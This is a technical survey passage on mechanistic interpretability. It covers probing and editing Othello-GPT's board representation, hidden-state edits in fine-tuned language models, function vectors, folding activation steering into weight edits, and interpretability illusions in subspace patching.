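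Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. The network received no description of the board, the disc colours or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues left out every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

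### Editing a square

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong in every layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong in the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe got at least 25 percent wrong on an untrained network, which suggests that the probe wasn't flexible enough to achieve its accuracy just by computing the board from traces of the move list.

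They then used the nonlinear probe to edit the board. Training a probe normally means keeping the activations fixed and adjusting the probe's weights. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x until the probe's output matched the board they wanted:

x_new = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss on the new board)

The number α sets the size of each step. Suppose it is our turn, A4 is empty, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of ours. We can play A4 because it traps B4. If we edit B4 to be ours, A4 no longer traps anything in that row, and the model should stop predicting A4 unless another line makes it legal.

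For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. Errors come in pairs because an illegal move takes the place of each missed legal one, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 6 percent of the edited cases contained any errors.

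The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT's later layers apply the rules correctly even to many boards that never occurred in training, whereas in the hand-built network the unreachable pattern (1, 1) led to the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues got the best results by editing the last token's activations in five successive stages of the network. In one example, they changed a disc at a single layer and the next layer changed it back, similar to the self-repair seen in language models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that several layers may build the board representation while also using it, so a variable readable at one layer may need edits at several.

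### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda proposed that the model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. This explained the failure of linear probes more simply than the nonlinear representation that the failure had suggested. One neuron responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, but on the next player's turn it responded to the opposite colours. Recording discs this way makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players.

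To see why this defeats a linear probe, let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white

A black disc that stays in place has m = 1 on black's turns and m = −1 on white's turns, and a white disc has the reverse, so m alone doesn't help to predict the colour. The colour depends on the product of m and t, which a linear probe can't compute because it can only add multiples of them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did this.

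In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that, in the best layer, a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75.0 percent for "black", "white" and "empty". Even the 75 percent may not involve any tracking of flipped discs, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that one can predict about 76 percent of squares from where each player placed discs, ignoring every later colour change.

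The new probe also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at several layers. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

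Once we know whose turn it is, we can translate between "black or white" and "mine or yours", but the two descriptions lead to different edits. To make F5 black, we have to add the "mine" direction when black is about to move and the "yours" direction when white is. The circuit M* in the pairs task raised a similar difficulty, because setting one variable of the original algorithm required a rule that depended on other variables.

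A failed search for a variable may therefore mean only that we chose an awkward variable. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that calculates gravity using a neuron for the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description may be more natural because gravity depends on the square.

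### When a readable board can't be edited

The approach also works on other models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes to read and edit the board in a model trained on chess games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

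But being able to read the board from a model's activations doesn't guarantee that editing it will change the model's moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read 99.5 percent of squares in the last two layers of their eight-layer model, but editing the board there hardly affected its moves, probably because the model had already used the board by then. They could also read much of the board in a one-layer model that played legal moves about 95 percent of the time, but editing the board had little effect at any point.

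How well edits work also depends on the rules of the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained identical transformers on standard Othello and three simpler versions. Probes could read the board well in all of them, but each simplification made edits less effective. In one version, trapped discs don't change colour, so every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. Since a square's colour never varies, the model can predict legal moves from which squares are occupied and doesn't need to store colour separately. This doesn't explain the results for every version, because edits also became much less effective in one where discs still changed colour and the model still had to track the whole board.

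Brodjian and colleagues also tried a simulated world in which two discs move in two dimensions and the model sees only a strip of pixels. Editing along a probe's directions failed to move a disc to chosen coordinates. Another method succeeded by learning to produce a whole activation vector from the discs' positions and velocities and replacing the model's vector with it. So when a probe-based edit fails, another method may still be able to set the state.

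Othello-GPT doesn't seem to use a single algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that from about mid-game on, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the full board. Board edits still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may use both shortcuts and its representation of the board.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the model's neurons with short rules. For example, one neuron known from earlier work marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Short rules were good predictors of activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Away from the centre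 of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons are thus fairly specific to their pattern, but the model usually has other ways to predict the same move.

Training data also affects whether a model treats identical boards the same way. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games. When two different sequences of moves led to the same board, the model could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after the other. The model trained on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues found that probes on that second model could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move broke, but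 they haven't tested whether edits along the probe directions make the model break the rules.

### A hidden bit that the next move acts on

The Othello edits test only one prediction, so they don't show whether the model would build on the edited board after a second move. Nanda and colleagues point out that an eight-layer transformer can't make 60 updates one after another, so it must work out much of each board directly from the list of moves, which the edit leaves unchanged.

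Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task in which each state follows from the previous one. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. Each of the eight states has two "visible" bits and one "hidden" bit, and the model writes all three. The hidden bit is called hidden because it depends on the order of the moves, while the visible bits can be found just by counting how often each move occurs.

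The moves form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Shih and colleagues used the two groups of eight in which order matters: the quaternion group, Q8, and the dihedral group, D8, which consists of the rotations and reflections of a square. We can write the rules for D8 as follows:

- Q flips the first visible bit.
- T flips the second visible bit.
- Both moves also flip the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1 before the move.
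- W undoes Q.

If all three bits start at 0, applying Q and then T sets the visible bits to 11 and the hidden bit to 1. Applying T and then Q also sets the visible bits to 11, but the hidden bit ends at 0.

Suppose the model has just written the state with visible bits 11 and hidden bit 1. The edit changes the hidden bit to 0 in the model's activations, but the text still shows 1. If the next move is Q, a model that uses the edited state should write a hidden bit of 1.

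| State used | Next move | Next visible bits | Next hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 11, hidden 1 | Q | 01 | 0 |
| Edited: 11, hidden 0 | Q | 01 | 1 |
| Edited: 11, hidden 0 | W | 01 | 0 |

To make the edit, Shih and colleagues calculated the model's average activations for each state at the token that shows the hidden bit. The new activation vector in layer 12 is

h_new = h + P (average for the edited state − average for the original state)

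where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace. The full vector has 3,584 dimensions. In practice one dimension was enough for Q8 and two for D8.

After the edit, the next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 percent of cases for Q8 and 91 percent for D8. Similar edits in random directions or outside the chosen subspace produced a match in only about 2 percent of cases. This rate is well below 50 percent because a model unaffected by the edit still applies the move to the original state.

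### Did the edit supply a state or an answer?

An edit could also produce the right next bit by pushing the model towards a particular answer. To test for this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, as in the last two rows of the table above. The model's answer usually changed to match the new move. The move-swap gap is the rate at which the answer fits the actual move minus the rate at which it fits the alternative.

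Another control replaced the averages with activations from a single real run. Because the prompt lists all the moves at the start, the activations at one state might already contain the answer to the next step. To test this, Shih and colleagues took the desired state from a run whose next hidden bit was the opposite of the correct one for the current move. In Q8, the model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases and the answer from the other run in 20 percent.

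They repeated the tests in Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, with even better results.

| Test | Qwen, Q8 | Qwen, D8 | Mistral, Q8 | Mistral, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bit matches the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move-swap gap | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting-answer gap | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These controls rule out an edit that pushes the model towards one fixed answer. But an edit that simply made the model reverse its next hidden bit would pass all three tests, because in both groups, flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it after the move. A variable with more than two values would allow a stricter test.

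Shih and colleagues show that the next step reads the edited token. In Q8, blocking one attention connection from that token in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the edit's effect, while blocking a matching connection from the visible bits removed almost none. In D8, the effect depended on several connections, and blocking four of them removed 69 percent of it.

The edit worked only in the model trained to write each state. Shih and colleagues also tested the original Qwen model and a version trained to give only the final state. A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in both models, because the bit was printed in the text, but after the edit the models' next answers were no better than chance.

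In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the trained model wrote those states itself, the next bit matched the edited state in 90 percent of cases for D8 and 66 percent for Q8, and the final answer matched in 85 and 72 percent, respectively. These figures cover only runs in which the model made no mistakes before the edit. The later matches may also come partly from the text, because once the model has written a state that follows from the edit, it can continue from that state.

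### The same answer from a different edit

Many researchers change a model's behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed direction that they add to its activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced a kind that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They built one like this:

1. Give the model prompts with several correct examples, such as pairs of opposites, and record the average output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at the last token.
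2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert each head's average output into the shuffled prompts, one head at a time, and measure how much the correct answer's probability rises.
4. Add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, adding the resulting function vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. The test included only questions that GPT-J could answer when given correct examples. The vector had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it causes later layers to carry out the task.

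Shih and colleagues asked whether a function vector could change the hidden bit in the same way as their own state edit. They built vectors for Q8 from the outputs of five attention heads. These vectors produced the desired next state in 64 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the state edit. But they changed the activations about twice as much, and in a mostly different direction. Only 6 to 13 percent of the change's squared length lay in the subspace that the state edit used.

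This doesn't prove that the function vector works in a completely different way, because later layers might still turn it into the same state. But anyone who looked only at the answers could easily have concluded that both edits changed the same variable. To show that an edit changed a state that later steps use, and not just the answer, we have to vary the next operation and check that the result changes as the rules require.

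Ordinary language tasks rarely have such clear rules, so Shih and colleagues tested them less directly, by checking whether a function vector recreates the activations the model has when it performs the task normally. They tested Qwen2.5 on putting verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 on translating English words into Spanish. For each model, they selected one task, layer and steering strength because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how steering usually behaves.

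Each test started with a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. The researchers edited the activations at the last token and measured how much the right answer gained over a wrong one. The table gives each gain as a percentage of the gain from copying in activations from a prompt with correct example answers, at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
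|---|---|---|
| Activations from a correct prompt, from the chosen layer onwards | 100 | 100 |
| Activations from a correct prompt, one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

The natural size of a change is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they stopped working when Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical size. The direction clearly mattered in Llama, since other vectors of the same length didn't help, but in Qwen the other task's vector worked at least as well as the right one.

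Part of the difference in size comes from the chosen strengths, which multiplied the original vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Without these multipliers, the vectors would have been about 5 times the natural change in Qwen and 2.6 times in Llama.

The choice of layer may also explain why the natural activations had so little effect. The function vectors came from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues added them at layers 7 and 8. In a normal run, information about the task may not yet have reached the last token by those layers. Copying the last token's activations at one layer also leaves the shuffled examples in place, so they can still affect later layers.

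Another experiment tested whether the model quickly turns a function vector into a task state of its own. Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had created a lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. Across 14 vectors in the two models, the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama.

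## Writing a steering direction into the weights

A function vector works only while someone adds it to the activations. To make the change permanent, we need a weight edit that has the same effect on every input. For a single linear layer, we can derive the exact edit with algebra. In a whole transformer, a weight edit often only approximates the activation edit, and some activation edits can't be reproduced by any fixed weight edit.

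Most steering vectors come from comparing activations, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual methods. The simplest takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Truthful" and "Deceptive". A more robust method averages this difference over many examples with and without the desired behaviour.

### One linear layer

A linear layer turns its input x into h = Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is the bias. Adding a vector s to the output gives

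h + s = Wx + (b + s)

so adding s to the activations is the same as adding it to the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, therefore treat a steering vector as a special case of a weight edit.

Concept erasure, which removes a direction d of length 1, also has a matrix form:

h − (d · h)d = (I − ddᵀ)h = (I − ddᵀ)Wx + (I − ddᵀ)b

The weight edit replaces W with (I − ddᵀ)W and b with (I − ddᵀ)b, where I is the identity matrix and ddᵀ keeps only the part of a vector along d. To set the amount along d to a constant c, we remove the direction and then add cd to the bias. For a subspace with several directions, we replace ddᵀ with the matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace.

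For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), let b be (0, 1), and let d be (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | New rows of W | New b | Output for x = (1, 0) | Output for x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Add 5d | (2, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 5) | (5, 6) | (4, 5) |
| Remove d | (0.80, 0.64), (−0.60, −0.48) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0.32, −0.24) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Set d to 5 | (0.80, 0.64), (−0.60, −0.48) | (2.52, 4.36) | (3.32, 3.76) | (3.16, 3.88) |

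Without an edit, the two outputs have components of 2.8 and 1.4 along d. Adding 5d raises these to 7.8 and 6.4, so they still differ, while the last edit sets both to 5. If we edited W but not the bias, every output would keep a component of 0.8 along the direction we meant to remove.

All of these are affine edits, which multiply h by a fixed matrix M and add a fixed vector s. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rules:

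- To edit a layer's output, replace W with MW and b with Mb + s.
- To edit a layer's input, replace W with WM and b with b + Ws.

A bias acts on every token of every prompt, so it matches a steering vector added at every token, but not an edit to a single token, such as the hidden-bit edit in the previous section.

### What changes in a transformer

The first difficulty comes from the residual stream. If the stream holds r before a layer and the layer adds h, the stream afterwards is r + h. Adding a constant to h has the same effect as adding it to the sum, but removing the component of h along d leaves whatever earlier layers wrote along d. If r is (3, 4), the stream still has a component of 5 along d after the edit. As Zhu and Khalili point out, r reaches the next layer along a path that has no weight matrix to change.

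Normalisation is another obstacle. Most language models rescale the stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. If the stream is (3, 4), adding (3, 4) doubles it, and the rescaling cancels the change. If the stream is (4, −3), the same addition gives (7, 1), which turns it by 45 degrees, and rescaling doesn't undo that. Because the effect depends on the stream, we generally can't move an edit made before normalisation into the weights after it. We can move an edit made after normalisation into the weights, but we have to change every matrix that reads the result, such as the query, key and value matrices in an attention layer.

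Some models also have no biases. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran into this with Gemma 3, whose MLP layers end in a matrix and nothing else. Suppose that matrix receives activations z, which average μ. We can try to produce the shift s by adding a rank-one matrix:

Δ = sμᵀ / ‖μ‖², which gives Δz = s × (μ · z) / ‖μ‖²

The shift is exactly s when z equals μ. With μ = (1, 1) and z = (1, 0), it is half of s. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) also describes rank-one weight updates as steering vectors whose strength depends on the input. Mazzawi and colleagues chose their matrix by least squares, to bring the shift as close as possible to its target over a sample of real activations. Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so they also had to adjust the target for that step.

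### Values that come from another input

An interchange intervention replaces P h_base, the part of the base activation inside a subspace, with P h_source. If the source never changes, P h_source is a constant, and the rules above turn the swap into a weight edit for that layer. But a different source needs a different bias. For the same base prompt, the model should answer "Japan" when Paris takes its country from Tokyo and "Egypt" when it takes its country from Cairo. A network with fixed weights always computes the same output probabilities for the same prompt, so no single weight edit can implement both swaps.

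We could make a separate edit for each value, as we did when fixing B1 at 1 or 0 in the hand-built network. For the country, we might use the average of the relevant part over many Japanese cities, but the edited layer would then write "Japan" for Paris, Cairo and words that aren't cities. ROME mostly avoids this by making its rank-one update depend on the subject's key.

### Steering that adapts to the activation

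A constant vector pushes every activation equally far, including those that already have the desired property. Zhu and Khalili wanted a push that adapts to the activation but still fits into fixed weights. They train a probe with a quadratic score,

f(h) = hᵀQh + q · h + constant

where Q is a symmetric matrix and q is a vector, and then move the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest:

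h_new = h + α(2Qh + q) = (I + 2αQ)h + αq

This edit is affine, so it folds exactly into a linear layer. For example, the one-dimensional score −(h − 5)²/2 is highest at h = 5 and gives the edit h + α(5 − h). With α = 0.5, the edit moves 1 to 3 and 9 to 7, whereas adding a constant would move both in the same direction. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or lower give affine edits. Edits from other smooth scores have to be computed while the model runs.

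They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by editing the output of one attention head in Llama 2. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The last column is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, to penalise a model that avoids mistakes by saying little.

| Steering direction | True (%) | True × informative (%) |
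|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, adapts to the activation | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| Quadratic probe, average direction only | 38.6 | 13.5 |
| Linear probe | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Difference in means | 39.5 | 18.8 |

The second row uses the same trained probe but replaces its varying direction with the average one. This removes nearly all of its advantage over the linear probe, so the gain comes from adapting the direction to each activation. However, the difference in means came fairly close to the quadratic probe and did less damage to ordinary text prediction, with a loss of 2.17 on unrelated text compared with 2.41 for the quadratic probe.

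### Small changes to weights and activations

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, including weights on both sides of a nonlinear function. No exact folding rule covers this, but for small changes there is an approximate one. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derived it in March 2026 for the gated MLP layers in most current language models:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

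The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and φ is a nonlinear function with slope φ′. If we shift the input by a small Δh, the output changes by about

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If we instead change the three matrices slightly, we get the same expression with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh, plus an extra term, ΔW_d m. These replacements have the same form as a shift in the input. The extra term, which comes from changing the last matrix, has a counterpart in steering after the MLP but not in steering before it.

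Adila and colleagues go one step further and steer after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the whole block's output, so steering the MLP alone could miss much of what fine-tuning changes. At every layer they add

W₂W₁h

where W₁ reduces the activation to eight numbers and W₂ expands it again. They train these two small matrices and leave the rest of the model alone.

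The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks relative to full fine-tuning, in percentage points. LoRA, a common, lightweight form of fine-tuning, adds a product of two thin matrices to the weights. The method in the last row learns one constant vector per layer, so it is steering in the narrow sense.

| Method | Parameters trained (%) | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | Qwen 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
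| LoRA | 0.41–0.45 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Small matrices after each block | 0.04 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One vector after each block | 0.003 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

On every model tested, the small matrices came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, a small gap for so few parameters, although LoRA did better on Qwen. Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the steered and fine-tuned models compute their answers in the same way. Much of the result depends on letting the shift vary with the activation.

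The two kinds of edit can produce different functions. For example, suppose a block computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Its output has slope 2 for positive x and slope 1 for negative x. Rescaling F, as fine-tuning its last matrix would, changes only the first slope. Multiplying the whole output, as linear steering after the block would, keeps the first slope at twice the second. Neither edit alone can turn the block into the absolute value of x, which has slopes of 1 and −1, but rescaling F by −2 and multiplying the output by −1 does.

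Adila and colleagues state that their equivalence is local and may fail for large changes, because adding separate effects ignores how they interact. If two multiplied factors each grow by 1 percent, adding their separate effects misses only 0.01 percent of the original product, but if each grows by 50 percent, it misses 25 percent. They also steered at every layer, so their results don't separate the benefit of the location from the benefit of editing so many layers. They didn't study side effects in detail.

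### From trained weights back to a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same kind of approximation in reverse. They first train LoRA weight changes that make a model answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They then multiply a weight change by a strength t and calculate how fast the activations at one layer change as t increases from zero. The average over many prompts is the steering vector:

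v = average of ∂h/∂t at t = 0

The approximation ignores the curvature of the activations as t grows and the differences between prompts. Kunda and colleagues bound both resulting errors and train an extra correction to reduce them.

On average over three models, a classifier found the requested style in 46.4 percent of answers with these vectors and 30.3 percent with the best existing steering method. The lead was 39.3 points for Qwen 2.5, but only 3.3 for Mistral and 0.7 for Gemma 4. Applying the weight changes themselves, at every layer, gave 79.9 percent, so the vectors lost much of the effect. Part of this gap may be because they acted at a single layer. The drop was largest for analogies, from 74.8 percent with the weight changes to 19.8 percent with the vectors. An analogy has to fit the question, so adding the same vector for every prompt may be a poor substitute for changed weights,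 whose effect depends on the prompt.

### Steer2Edit

A steering vector can also help decide which weights to edit. In Sun, Yan and colleagues' *Steer2Edit* (2026), each attention head and each MLP neuron gets its own rank-one update:

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

The method sets the three parts in turn:

- v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the edit changes the component's output only along that direction.
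- k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. It makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v, in either direction.
- λ sets the size. It depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input.

The formula for the size is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, any component with |g| below 0.2 gets no edit. A component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5.

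Substituting k̂ into the update gives a simpler description:

W + ΔW = (I + a v̂v̂ᵀ)W, where a = λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

So Steer2Edit multiplies what each component writes along v by 1 + a. If a were −1, the edit would remove the component's output along v, as in the two-dimensional example. Adding v to the activations instead changes them by the same amount whether or not the component was writing anything along v.

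Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three methods that steer at run time, at settings where performance on unrelated tasks was equal. On TruthfulQA, Steer2Edit beat the best of the three by 9.8 percent on average at preferring a true answer to a plausible false one. In reasoning models, it beat the best by 12.2 percent at shortening the written reasoning. The truthfulness edits fell mostly on a few attention heads, while the edits for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers.

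The improvement in these results must come from choosing which components to edit and from letting the edit depend on the input, not from storing the edit in the weights. Multiplying each component's output by I + a v̂v̂ᵀ at run time would give the same answers, but less conveniently.

Xu and colleagues also found that putting an edit in the weights doesn't prevent its side effects. They compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes at a single layer, and varied the strength of each. For a prompt asking for a restaurant review, for example, they would measure how strongly the model prefers a positive review to a negative one, and how likely it is to write a usable review. With all three methods, the preference first grew roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off. The chance of a usable answer was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit got stronger. They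 suggest that strong edits of any kind push activations away from the states that later layers learned to handle.

### Turning a prompt into a weight patch

An instruction in a prompt also changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how to reproduce that change with a weight edit. Let a be the attention output at some token without the instruction, and let a + δ be the output with it. If W is the first matrix of the following MLP, the smallest edit that makes up for the missing instruction is

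ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The MLP therefore receives the same signal as before. The residual stream also carries δ past the MLP, so a full transformer block needs a bias change as well. With both, the prompted and patched versions of a small 10-layer transformer agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise extends the construction to every block, and the matrix update stays rank one.

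This match is exact for only one token. With the matrix W from the two-dimensional example and a token with a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), the patch changes the rows of W to (3, 1) and (1, 0). The patched output is (3, 1), as required. Another token with a = (0, 1) and the same δ should give (2, 0), but the patch leaves its output at (1, 0). For this reason, a fixed weight edit usually can't reproduce an instruction's effect exactly across tokens, even though the instruction stays the same.

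Mazzawi and colleagues look for the best compromise over many tokens. The best constant shift is the average of δ, which is the difference-in-means steering vector for text with and without the instruction. The best matrix is

(Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

a least-squares solution much like the one that MEMIT uses to insert facts. They calculated these patches layer by layer for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, in most tasks from only 5 or 10 examples, and then tested the model without the instruction.

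| Task | Original model with the instruction (%) | Patched model without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a French word | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate a Spanish word | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up one of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the other two rows show accuracy. The method also worked for a change of style, rewriting toxic comments politely. Of the patched model's rewrites, 6.2 percent were toxic, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model with the instruction. The patched model kept less of the original meaning, scoring 62 for similarity to reference rewrites, compared with the original model's 68.

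The invented entries came from a small dictionary that the prompt normally contained. Mazzawi and colleagues calculated the patch using questions with a few fixed phrasings, such as what the value for a key "is" or "equals". When they tested it with new phrasings, such as what the dictionary stores under that key, accuracy fell from 91 to 43 percent for 32 entries but stayed at 100 percent for two. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because the patch had adapted to the wording of the questions as well as to the entries.

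## Right answers by the wrong route

The dictionary patch failed on reworded questions, so an ordinary test was enough to expose the problem. Other edits keep working on new inputs but still reveal little about how the network normally reaches its answers. Three small variables make this easy to study: the gender behind a pronoun, whether a verb is singular or plural, and the 1 carried when adding 27 and 64.

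### Two directions that do nothing alone

A language model should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he", and the same sentence about a queen with "she". Imagine that it carries the gender g in the residual stream, with −1 for a king and 1 for a queen. We want to know whether an MLP layer along the way also supplies the gender. This layer has two hidden units:

- h1 equals g, but its outgoing weights are zero, so nothing later depends on it.
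- h2 is 0 on every input, but later layers would respond if it changed.

The model's score for "she" over "he" is

score = g + 0 × h1 + 2 × h2

With the king as the base input, the layer holds (−1, 0) and the score is −1, so the model writes "he". With the queen as the source, the layer holds (1, 0). For a single direction v of length 1, the swap that DAS uses becomes

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

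| What we patch | Layer after the patch | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | he |
| h1 | (1, 0) | −1 | he |
| h2 | (−1, 0) | −1 | he |
| Both units | (1, 0) | −1 | he |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 | she |

In the last row, the source has a component of 0.71 along v and the base has −0.71. Multiplying v by the difference, 1.41, gives (1, 1), and adding this to the layer moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes as if we had found the model's gender variable, although the model gets its answer from g and doesn't use this layer.

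In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use the same arithmetic to explain what they call an interpretability illusion. A patch works only if the two inputs differ along its direction and later layers respond to that direction. The inputs differ along h1, but h1 is causally disconnected from the output. Later layers respond to h2, but it is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. The sum of the two directions meets both conditions. Patching along it produces the state (0, 1), an off-distribution activation like the impossible pattern (1, 1) in the hand-built network.

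### The order of two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

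They trained one DAS direction in that MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching either one should make the model act as if the two names were swapped.

To see what each patch relied on, they split its direction into a part that affects the MLP's outputs and a part that doesn't. Any direction can be split this way. The MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the outputs. If patching only the part that affects the outputs has a much weaker effect than the original patch, the original patch depended on differences that normally don't affect the outputs.

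| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5 | 0.2 |
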